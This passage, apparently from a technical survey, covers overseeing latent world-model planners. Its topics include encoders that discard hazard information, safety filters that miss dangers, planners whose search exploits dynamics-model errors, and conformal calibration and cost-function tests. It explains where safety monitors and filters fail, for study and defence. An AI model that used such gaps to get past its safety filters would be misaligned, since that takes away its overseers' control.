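To show that the last property is necessary, Mootz and colleagues replace the hidden variable in the margin with a function of it that levels off. If the function levels off at 0.5, the true margin is always at least $0.5 - z$, so $0.5 - z$ is a valid certificate. The variable is still hidden and still growing, but its effect on the margin has a known limit. Similarly, if wear can at most halve a cart's braking power, nobody has to measure the wear as long as the agent always plans for half-strength brakes, though it will then usually drive more cautiously than it needs to.

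Removing either of the other properties also helps. A hidden variable that shrinks on its own stays within a limited range. If the variable influences the latent state with some strength $c$, it can be recovered from how the latent state moves, but this requires dividing by $c$, which magnifies any noise when $c$ is small.

The system is artificial, but the cart-pole, a standard test problem, behaves the same way. A cart on a track has to balance a hinged pole. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so an encoder can keep just the pole's angle and rate of turning and still support perfect predictions. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same starting angle. In the first, the cart stood at the centre of a 4-metre track, and in the second, it was 1.5 metres off centre and moving outwards. The latent states and residuals were identical throughout,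 but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

Learned encoders seldom exclude a variable this completely. The latent state usually retains some information about it, and how much a monitor would need is an open question.

### What a lossy encoder costs

A guarantee about the latent state can still carry over to the physical system if the designer allows a large enough margin. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how large the margin must be to cover errors in the dynamics model. They use a barrier function $\phi$, which is positive in the region where the latent state should stay. In the dynamics model's predictions, the controller keeps $\phi$ from falling faster than $\alpha\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a rate the designer chooses. Close to the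 boundary, $\phi$ can therefore hardly fall, and below zero it has to rise.

The real latent state doesn't move exactly as the model predicts. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error in its predicted rate of change and $L$ the steepest slope of $\phi$. The error can then pull $\phi$ down by at most an extra $L\gamma$ per unit of time:

$$\dot{\phi} \ge -\alpha\phi - L\gamma.$$

At $\phi = -L\gamma/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so $\phi$ can't fall any further. If it starts above that level, it stays above it.

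This limits the latent score, but the true margin may vary along each fiber while the score stays the same. Lutkus and colleagues deal with this by certifying only latent states that no unsafe situation maps to. In the two-variable system there are none, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. Mootz and colleagues instead measure the variation. On each fiber they pick a reference situation, and they require that $\phi$ not overstate the true margin there. The fiber defect $D$ is the most by which the true margin at any other reachable situation on a fiber falls below the margin at its reference. The true margin then satisfies

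$$h \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D\right).$$

For example, with $L = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.4$, $\alpha = 4$ and $D = 0.4$, the true margin is at least $-(0.05 + 0.4) = -0.45$. Because this bound is negative, unsafe situations can still occur. To rule them out, the designer has to subtract 0.45 from the barrier function in advance and check that the controller can enforce the stricter version. If $\phi$ never rises above 0.45, the guarantee does not cover any situations.

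A better dynamics model reduces $\gamma$ but does not change $D$. In one of the paper's examples, the dynamics model is perfect, the barrier value is 0.5, and the hidden variable can lower the true margin by at most 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. When Mootz and colleagues made the hidden variable settle more slowly, the worst true margin fell to zero while the barrier value stayed at 0.5.

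### Detectability

Whether $D$ is finite depends on a property that control engineers call detectability. A system is detectable through its encoder if every change the encoder fails to show dies away by itself. For example, a system can still be detectable if the encoder misses a cable that swings for a few seconds and then settles, but not if it misses a motor that keeps getting hotter.

Safety requires slightly less than this, because a hidden motion that keeps growing does no harm if the true margin doesn't depend on it. Mootz and colleagues prove that, for linear systems whose visible part stays within bounds, every properly calibrated barrier function carries over with a finite margin if this weaker condition holds, and none does if it fails. An engineer who has the system's equations can check the condition before training anything, but those equations are usually unavailable for a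 robot that learns from camera images.

In that case $D$ has to be estimated. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cart-pole, each compressing four physical quantities into two numbers. Half were also trained so that a simple formula could recover the cart's position from the latent state. This cut the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to less than 1. The median estimate of $D$ fell from 0.80 to 0.03, and the two groups' estimates did not overlap.

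The dynamics model's prediction error was, if anything, somewhat larger on average for the encoders with the extra target, so an engineer who chose an encoder by prediction error might well have picked a worse one. With $\alpha$ set to 4, the estimated guarantee covered at least some situations for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra target, but for none of the 29 plain encoders that the researchers could compare. They had excluded one other plain encoder because its cart left the track, which happened while the barrier function was still at a comfortable 0.26.

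The other 59 encoders all kept the cart on the track, so the experiment doesn't show that plain encoders drive badly, only that this method could not have given grounds for trusting them. The encoders also read the true physical state rather than pictures, and the estimates of $D$ come from samples, so even the favourable results are diagnostic evidence rather than proof.

### When the sensors miss the danger

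Sometimes the information never reaches the encoder. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is currently violating a safety limit. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it happens but aren't enough to predict it reliably. The researchers produced both gaps with a real robot arm.

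In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter, which checks each action and can substitute a safer one, used a learned latent state. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter had both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

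The colour camera looks adequate on an ordinary accuracy test. A probe (a small model trained to read one property from the latent state) was 87% accurate at telling from a colour picture whether the wax was overheating. But most of the pictures were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe pictures equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They prefer to measure mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about safety that a picture removes. They estimate this at 22% for colour pictures and 80% for infrared.

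To fix this, they used the infrared camera only during training. The new model received colour pictures but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. As expected, the mutual information did not improve, because the training added no information to the colour pictures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely, without being able to infer how hot the wax was. As a result, its filter intervened earlier than the filter that used the infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures.

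For the prediction gap, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The colour camera clearly showed a spill once it had started, but for more than half of the movements that caused one, the camera-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. A model that also had a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to set a threshold with a stated failure probability. They aimed to let through about 12% of spilling movements. This required the camera-only system to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the system with touch could allow anything below 24%. Both then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only system allowed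 the movement in only 18% of trials and the system with touch in 60%. Calibration made the camera-only system as safe as the other one, but it refused more harmless movements because it still lacked the information that touch provides.

The result was more worrying in a simulated version of the wax test, where the safety policy learned to keep a vehicle on a hot surface. The vehicle started there and had to leave before it overheated, but in the colour pictures used to train the policy, it looked burnt only after it had left. Staying therefore avoided every picture of a burnt vehicle, while the vehicle kept overheating.

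### When training discards it

An encoder can also lose information that its sensors supply. LeWorldModel's training, for example, penalises prediction errors and keeps the latent states spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can achieve the best possible score on both objectives while discarding everything unstable about a system.

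The proof uses a system with a stable part, which settles down, and an unstable part, which diverges like a pole tipping over. The stable part moves independently of the unstable one. If an encoder keeps only the stable part, its latent state can be predicted perfectly, and rescaling its output gives exactly the spread that training requires. The training record therefore shows no problem, but no controller that reads only this latent state can stop the pole from falling.

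In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), Toso and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to make the latent states carry information about actions. If the encoder gives the different results of two actions the same latent state, prediction is easy, but nobody can tell from the latent states which action the agent took. The researchers therefore train another network to recover a sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that perfect recovery forces the encoder to keep every direction in which the actions can move the system during that sequence.

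In a simulated cart-pole task with camera input, the change raised the success rate of one kind of controller from zero out of ten trials to ten out of ten. This controller relies on an accurate linear approximation of the dynamics around the balance point. A planner using the cross-entropy method succeeded in all ten trials even with the old training, so the old encoder can't have lost the tipping motion completely. But with the old training, the planner failed on a harder task, moving a simulated two-legged robot less than a metre on average, compared with 9.15 metres with the new training and 14.43 metres when it used the true simulator.

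Other researchers have found similar losses in LeWorldModel's encoder without looking for instability. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained the model on scenes with two balls, one bouncing freely and one that the agent pushes. The distances between latent states reflected the position of the bouncing ball but not that of the ball the agent pushes, and planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials. When the researchers also trained the model so that both positions could be recovered from the latent state, success rose to 92.4%. *PhyLatent* (2026) examines a cube-moving task in which the planner chose a plan that left the cube 10 centimetres from its goal, when another plan would have brought it within 1.5 centimetres.

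These losses were easy to notice because the agents failed, but an agent can also do well with a poor latent state. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tried to recover positions and speeds from the latent states of Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel in three simple simulated tasks. They recovered positions well but speeds less accurately, especially when the models had learned from images. Dreamer and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that a latent state can similarly hold enough information for good average reward but not enough to predict an accident. This is a particular concern for value-equivalent models such as MuZero, because their training doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping information about a hazard that has never affected the score.

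### What an overseer can do

The remedy depends on where the information was lost. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that every encoder gives two situations the same latent state if their sensor readings are the same. A second encoder can recover only information that the sensors recorded and the first encoder dropped. For the wax and the rice, the overseer therefore needs another sensor or must accept a more cautious robot. If a person can see the hazard in the camera image, the encoder needs fixing.

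An overseer can test whether an encoder has kept information about a hazard by giving it two scenes that differ only in that hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian did this with a simulated ball in a maze that contained one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed and proposed action, but placed the block so that the action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was plainly visible in the pictures, but a filter that used the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

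The planner's encoder had been through the action-recovery training that Toso and colleagues recommend. That training favours what the agent's actions can change, and the ball couldn't push the block, which may be why the training didn't help. The problem also wasn't visible in the filter's overall record. The filter was calibrated to let through 2% of dangerous actions and let through 1.8%, but it let through 15% of those where the block caused the danger.

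Training an encoder with safety labels can help, but the evidence on how to do it is mixed. When the researchers added safe/unsafe labels to the training of the planner's own encoder, the filter distinguished only 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the labels reached 86%, and its filter also refused fewer safe actions. But in the October cart-pole experiment, adding a target to the encoder's own training was very effective. That target was a position rather than a yes-or-no label, it had ten times the weight in training, and the encoder didn't have to extract it from an image. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. A separate encoder looks like the safer choice for now, although the planner will still propose routes through the block.

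Scene pairs are easy to make. A simulator can produce hundreds, and with a real robot someone can take a picture, move a box, and take another. If the two latent states are practically identical, the overseer knows that no check on those states will work. A difference between them is less informative, because later parts of the system may not use it. Adding safety labels to the planner's encoder moved the paired latent states about a thousand times further apart, relative to the typical distance between scenes, but the planner's filter still missed nine pairs in ten.

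The test also covers only hazards that someone thinks to stage. Two pans of wax that look alike but differ in temperature would have exposed the colour camera's weakness, but only an overseer who already suspected temperature mattered would have set them up.

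## The dynamics model: testing its predictions before deployment

An encoder that keeps every relevant fact is little help if the dynamics model predicts the wrong future. In principle, an overseer can easily test these predictions by giving the model a latent state and a few actions, having the agent carry out the same actions, and comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes afterwards. Control engineers have tested models in much the same way for decades, and their methods catch many bad ones. Testing is harder when the agent uses a planner, because the planner searches thousands of predictions for the most favourable one, which is more likely than most to be wrong.

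### Checking a model against recorded data

In system identification, an engineer varies a machine's inputs, such as the voltage of a pump, records its outputs, such as a water level, and fits a model to the record. The engineer then checks the model on data not used in the fitting. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) explains why with the extreme case of a model that has as many adjustable numbers as there are measurements. Such a model can match every measurement exactly, including the noise, and will most likely be useless. Engineers often fit the model on two thirds of the record and check it on the rest.

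Held-out data can expose this kind of overfitting, but not errors in conditions that appear nowhere in the record. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes a model of a vibrating system that did well on new data of the kind used to fit it. The model made much larger errors on another input signal with almost the same maximum strength and mix of frequencies, because that signal drove the system into states it had never reached under the first.

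Other tests check for patterns in the residuals, the differences between predicted and observed values. If the model has captured everything predictable, each residual should be unrelated to the inputs and to earlier residuals. Engineers call residuals white when they are unrelated to earlier ones. To test for whiteness, engineers correlate the residuals with themselves shifted by one step, then by two, and so on. For $N$ white residuals, these correlations typically differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a 3% significance level, which puts the limit at about $2.17/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.14 for 256 measurements. With that many measurements, a correlation of 0.3 would show that the model has missed something.

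Passing the residual test is weaker evidence than failing it, because ordinary correlations miss many nonlinear relationships and models with too many parameters often pass. The test is also uninformative when the residuals are less than about a thousandth of the output. This can happen with data from simulators that have no disturbances, which researchers use to train many latent planners.

Both residual tests check the model one step at a time, and the model receives the true measurement again after each step. *A Bird's Eye View* calls one-step prediction "close to useless for model validation", since even a poor model stays near the data if measurements keep correcting it. Multi-step simulation is far more demanding because the model gets only the starting state and the inputs, and must predict each later step from its own earlier predictions. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, a general-purpose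 model of two connected water tanks had an error of 0.057% when predicting one step ahead and 4.62% in simulation, about 80 times as much. A model based on the physics of the tanks had a simulation error below 2%.

Model invalidation is stricter in another way. The engineer states in advance how large disturbances and measurement errors can be, then checks whether any values within those limits could have produced the record. Suppose a model says that full braking lowers the cart's speed by 2 metres per second, give or take a disturbance of at most 0.1, and that the speedometer is accurate to within 0.05. If the model and limits are right and the speedometer shows 4.00 before braking, it must show between 1.80 and 2.20 afterwards. A reading of 2.30 would therefore prove that the model or one of the stated limits is wrong.

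Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, point out that engineers can invalidate a model but never prove it, because the next experiment may contradict it. They can also make a bad model fit the data by allowing for larger disturbances, but the model then predicts less. A neural dynamics model comes without limits on disturbances, so an overseer has to supply them. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) derives limits from samples of a system's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour doesn't change too abruptly between samples. Only a record outside the limits is conclusive, because it shows that the model doesn't match the system.

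### Step tests in refineries

Refineries and chemical plants have long used model predictive control, and their engineers test the model on the plant itself. In a traditional step test, they change one input, such as a valve setting, hold it there, and record how temperatures and flows settle before moving on to the next input. *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification* (Zhu, 2002) reports that testing a large unit this way takes 15 to 20 days of round-the-clock work. The test can show that the model has the direction, size or speed of a single response wrong, but it may reveal little about what happens when several inputs change together.

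An optimiser can exploit this gap. Suppose that opening either of two valves by one unit raises each of two temperatures by one degree. The engineers estimate the second valve's effect on the second temperature as 1.05 degrees, a 5% error, and estimate the other three effects correctly. The model then predicts that opening the second valve by 20 units and closing the first by 20 will raise the second temperature by one degree and leave the first unchanged. In the real plant, the two moves cancel out and neither temperature changes. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, warn that the optimiser may "exploit fictitious degrees of freedom" of this kind, and that the problem grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

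Newer tests move many inputs at once, often while a controller keeps the plant within its limits. Zhu, whose company sells software for such tests, says they take five days for a crude-oil unit and produce better models for control. Zhu attributes this improvement partly to the controller's feedback, which creates combinations of moves that stepping each input separately leaves out. Engineers then switch on the new controller and watch it for two or three weeks. Darby and colleagues estimate that 50–70% of the work in this last phase still goes into the models. Even then, engineers can't observe some situations, because certain operating limits matter only at certain times of year.

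### How small errors grow

The gap between one-step prediction and simulation has a simple mathematical explanation. Let $e$ be the largest error the dynamics model makes in one step from a correct latent state. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two latent states when the action is the same. If the rollout is off by $E_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step stretches this error to at most $L E_k$ and adds a new error of at most $e$:

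$$E_{k+1} \le L E_k + e.$$

The rollout starts with no error, so $E_1 \le e$, $E_2 \le e(1 + L)$, and after $H$ steps

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

If $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $eH$. For a one-step error of 0.01 and $L = 1.2$, ten steps give $0.01 \times (6.19 - 1)/0.2 \approx 0.26$, which is 26 times the original error. Small differences in $L$ matter a great deal over longer horizons:

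| $L$ | Bound after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved an early bound of this type, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proved one for latent world models. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) avoid the feedback by training a model to predict a whole block of future states at once. The model can still mispredict later states, but its errors don't compound.

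The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out. It also holds only if the error is at most $e$ for every state and action in the rollout, whereas a held-out test usually measures the average error over recorded states and actions.

Existing latent models drift quickly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel recorded sequences of random actions and compared the models' rollouts with the latent states their encoders computed from the real observations. On the cart-pole task with camera input, all three models' predictions diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

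One-step tests can also fail to show which of two models is better. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) compared planners in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, where every model's one-step error on noisy observations was mostly noise. Error over three steps was more informative, and the model with the lowest error also led to the fewest safety violations overall. But in the larger systems, its planner still scored 0.41 for violations, on a scale where 0 is the score for planning with the true system and 1 is the score for assuming that actions have no effect.

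### Low error and wrong rankings

A planner compares plans, so it can choose well even when its model makes the same error on all of them. Suppose three plans would end 1, 2 and 3 metres from the goal. One model predicts 4, 5 and 6 metres, and another predicts 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The second model's errors are much smaller, but it ranks the plans in reverse order.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, looked for this effect in four families of world models on four simulated tasks. They executed 300 different plans from the same starting state, which let them split each model's error into a part shared by all the plans and a part that varied between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of these, correcting only the varying part led to better choices than correcting only the shared part. An experiment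 with LeWorldModel gave the opposite result on two tasks, so an overseer can't safely ignore either part.

For LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues also picked the best 30 of the 300 plans twice, once by the predicted outcome and once by the actual outcome as encoded by the model. The two lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, while two lists picked at random would share 3. The plans came from the last round of a search, so they were probably similar and hard to rank, but a planner has to rank such plans.

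Prediction error can fall because the latent state has become worse. Removing the loss term that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out cut its five-step prediction error by a factor of about 10,000, but its agents did worse on every task. Multi-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a good dynamics model unless the encoder has passed its own tests.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

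The cart's dynamics model has never learned that walls stop carts. If every recorded journey ends before the wall, the held-out journeys do too, and the model can pass all the tests above. Suppose the operator then moves the mark to the far side of the wall. The model correctly predicts that stopping in front of the wall will miss the mark, but wrongly predicts that driving on will reach it. The planner therefore chooses to drive on, the one plan for which the model's prediction is badly wrong.

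This can happen even without such a blind spot. Suppose a planner uses a model to score 1,000 equally good plans, and the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one the model overestimates most. On average, that score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. The average overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 2.5 with 100, so it grows as the planner searches more plans.

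Real plans differ in quality, so searching still helps. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears better than average by about 4.6 times that standard deviation. On average, half of that advantage is real and the rest is error.

Errors are also seldom independent, because similar plans tend to share them. With a fixed list of plans, this usually weakens the effect. The cross-entropy method, however, draws new plans close to the best ones so far. If a plan ranks highly because of an error, the next round therefore searches around that error. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a limit on the prediction error for a planner's first candidates, but notes that the limit no longer applies directly once the search refines them.

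Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the damage in world models released by other researchers. In one task, an agent has to find its way between two rooms connected by a door. They executed the plan from every round of the cross-entropy method in a simulator, without replanning. The plan solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

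Of the 13 combinations of world model, task and search method tested, seven stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved before, while the other six lost at most 8%. This failure is common but not universal, so an overseer has to test each planner for it.

In the two-room task, the model's predicted cost was hardly better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from those that worked, and distance from the training data was no better. The search had selected both kinds of plan because their predicted endings looked like the goal. Keeping actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss from 52% to 37% in this task, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Part of the cause was that some recorded positions in the two-room training data didn't match the pictures. A model retrained with corrected positions solved 82% of the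 problems.

### Testing the plans that the planner chooses

A test on recorded behaviour estimates how wrong the model is about plans like the recorded ones. But the agent acts on the plans its search selects, so the validation data have to come from the planner's own choices. An overseer can take starting situations and goals from the intended use, run the planner with its usual number of candidates and rounds, execute the plan it chooses, and compare the predicted outcome with the actual one. Tian and colleagues recommend executing the plan after every round to find out whether the search itself is doing harm, and suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first check.

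Executing plans that the planner rejected also helps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) did this with two released models. On three of four simulated tasks, selecting plans by the models' scores worked better than selecting at random, but it often missed a successful plan that the search had already found. The agent's overall success rate hides such mistakes because replanning can make up for a bad choice.

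The overseer has to repeat the test whenever the model, the cost function or the search changes, because a new model has new errors for the planner to exploit. These tests are also riskier than tests on recorded data, since the plans most worth checking may be dangerous. A simulator avoids the danger but may share the model's errors, for example if the developer trained the model in it.

### Making the model's uncertainty count

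One long-standing remedy is to train several dynamics models on the same data from different random starting points. The members of such an ensemble tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. PETS, an agent from 2018, runs every candidate plan through several members and averages the results, so a plan that looks good to only one of them gets a mediocre score. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data alone, also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. For a planner that minimises cost, this amounts to

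$$\tilde{c}(z, a) = c(z, a) + \lambda\, u(z, a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose one plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 0.6 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$ the second plan wins, by 0.65 to 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the first wins, by 0.45 to 0.625. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, and too high a value makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar.

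The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats agreement among the models as a reason for confidence, but agreement is weak evidence when the models all learned from the same data. Five models trained on journeys that never reached the wall may all predict that the cart will drive through it. The uncertainty estimate is also learned, so the search can exploit its errors by choosing plans whose cost and uncertainty the model underestimates.

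Tian and colleagues added a different kind of penalty. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action between two consecutive predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. The penalty raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the models tested. It works because a plan that exploits the dynamics model's errors often contains actions that don't fit the change between predicted states. A planner might still exploit an error if the small network infers the planned actions from the wrong predicted states.

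### Collecting the missing data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that most such errors come from gaps in the training data. They recorded 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, together with the actions and rewards, and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they distinguish three forms:

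- the encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one, for example by showing the walls of a different maze;
- the dynamics model ignores the action;
- a rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play.

An overseer can test whether a dynamics model ignores actions by swapping the recorded actions between examples. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored if the swap raises the prediction error by less than 10%. A model that ignores actions is useless for comparing plans, however realistic its predictions look.

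They also tested three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted latent state into a picture, encodes that picture, and measures how far the result is from the original state. The second measures how much a prediction changes while the model is computing it, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with rollout accuracy.

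This result need not conflict with the finding by Tian and colleagues that no score reliably identified bad plans. Hansen and Wang calculated their correlation on recorded sequences, whereas Tian and colleagues examined plans that a search had already selected for their favourable predictions. A signal can work well on recorded sequences but fail on plans selected by a search. Nobody has yet tested these three signals on such plans.

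Hansen and Wang get around the problem by turning the search against the model. Their agent looks for the plan with the highest warning signal, executes it, and adds the result to the training data. On the ten tasks left out of training, they collected 50 runs per task in several ways, retrained the model and let it plan. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Source of the new data | Average score |
|---|---|
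| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Plans with a high warning signal | 0.325 |
| Trained expert agents | 0.362 |
| Human players | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

Choosing the data by warning signal recovered more than half of the gain from expert data, while random data didn't help. The averages rest on three attempts per task, so small differences mean little. A score of 0.39 also leaves much room for failure, although the search and the reward predictor may account for some of the failures. "Preventable" is therefore too strong for these results, but targeted collection is clearly better than adding data at random. Targeted collection on a real robot would need close supervision, because it sends the robot where the model's predictions are least reliable.

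### Conformal prediction

More data can improve a model, but an overseer may still not know how far to trust its next prediction. Conformal prediction can quantify this, whatever the model's quality. For a planner, a useful error score is the actual cost of a plan minus its predicted cost, which is large when the model predicted too low a cost. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside $n$ cases that played no part in training, and compute the error score of each.
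2. Choose an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
4. For a new case, state that the error score will be at most $q$.

The guarantee is that this statement holds with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$P(s_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.3, there is at least a 95% probability that the next plan's actual cost will be at most 0.3 above its predicted cost. For $\alpha = 0.005$, $k$ would be 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the method can't give a finite limit that fails this rarely without more calibration data.

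The proof assumes only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than $q$. The errors needn't follow a bell curve, and the model needn't be good, since a poor model gets a large $q$. Successive frames of one recording are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. An engineer can instead treat each whole run as one case and use the run's largest error as its score.

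The 95% is an average over all situations, so the limit can fail far more often in one kind of situation, as the ball-maze filter did when the movable block caused the danger.

A limit calibrated on randomly chosen plans may not hold for the plan a planner selects, because selection breaks exchangeability. Suppose an engineer correctly calibrates $q$ on random plans, so that each plan's error has a 5% chance of exceeding it. The planner then compares 20 equally good plans with independent errors. By taking the one with the lowest predicted cost, it takes the one the model overrates most. Its error stays within $q$ only if all 20 errors do, so the chance of failure is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 1,000 plans, failure is practically certain.

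The engineer can restore the guarantee by calibrating on plans the planner selects. For each calibration case, the engineer draws a starting situation at random from the intended use, and the planner runs its full search and executes the plan it chooses. If the next situation comes from the same source and the planner is unchanged, the cases are exchangeable again. In a simulator, the engineer could instead execute every candidate plan and score the situation by the largest error among them. The resulting limit covers whichever candidate the planner picks, but it is usually looser.

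Both versions are no longer valid if the planner uses $q$, for instance by avoiding plans whose predicted cost plus $q$ is too high. The planner then chooses different plans from those in the calibration set, so the engineer has to recalibrate with the new rule in place.

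## The cost and value functions: what makes one plan rank above another

A dynamics model predicts the outcome of each plan, and the scoring functions determine which outcomes the agent tries to bring about. Two planners with the same encoder and dynamics model can do opposite things if they score outcomes differently. A latent planner's aims therefore lie in its scoring functions, which an overseer can examine without having the agent act.

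### Where the scores come from

The simplest scoring function is a cost that a person writes down, such as the cart's squared distance from its goal state. The formula is short, but its meaning depends on the encoder, because it compares lists of numbers that a network produced.

Other planners use a learned reward model, a network trained on recorded examples to predict the reward for each step. If those examples include no collisions, the network can't learn from them that collisions are bad.

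A planner with a short horizon also needs some estimate of what happens afterwards. TD-MPC2 and MuZero get it from a learned value function $V$, which stands for everything beyond the last predicted state. With costs in place of rewards, the score becomes

$$J = c(z_1) + c(z_2) + \dots + c(z_H) + V(z_H).$$

$V$ can account for most of the total. If every future step has the same cost and each step counts 1% less than the one before, a planner that looks five steps ahead adds up only about 5% of the total itself, and $V$ supplies the other $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$. $V$'s estimate also assumes that the agent will keep acting much as it did in training, so it may be wrong once an overseer starts blocking some of the agent's actions.

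### One weight, three different plans

The cart's planner originally chose plan B. Suppose the operator wants to spare the brakes and adds 0.1 times the square of each action to the cost. Or suppose the operator prefers slow driving and instead adds 0.1 times the square of the speed after each step. The predictions stay the same, but the scores change:

| Plan | Predicted outcome | Original cost | With braking penalty | With speed penalty |
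|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops 8 metres from the wall | 2.24 | 3.04 | **2.64** |
| B | Stops 4 metres from the wall | **0.88** | 1.68 | 2.88 |
| C | Hits the wall at 2 metres per second | 1.12 | **1.52** | 4.72 |

Each plan ranks first under one of the three costs. Once the weight on braking exceeds 0.06, plan C, which ends in a collision, ranks above plan B, even though the operator raised the weight only to reduce wear. The new ranking is visible in the scores immediately, but someone watching the cart wouldn't notice it at first because both plans begin with a second of coasting.

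### What an overseer can test

An overseer can test the cost function on pictures of chosen outcomes, as in the cart example. This works for any planner whose cost function can score encoded images. During planning, however, the function scores predicted latent states, which can differ from anything the encoder produces. A thorough test therefore also includes final predicted states from the planner's own rollouts, each paired with the actual outcome.

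To compare the cost function's rankings with human judgements, an overseer needs only pairs of outcomes and people to say which is better. For the cart, a person would probably rank B first, A second and the collision last. The original cost ranks B first, the collision second and A last. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree only on whether a collision is better than stopping early. An average rate of agreement would not show how serious that disagreement is, so the overseer has to weight disagreements by how much harm they could do.

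Swapping the cost function while keeping the world model fixed helps locate a fault. If the planner picks a dangerous plan under the original cost function but a safe one under a carefully written replacement, the fault is probably in the original. If the plan is still dangerous, the overseer should look at the encoder, the dynamics model or the search. If the score includes a learned value function, the overseer has to replace that too, because it predicts the old cost.

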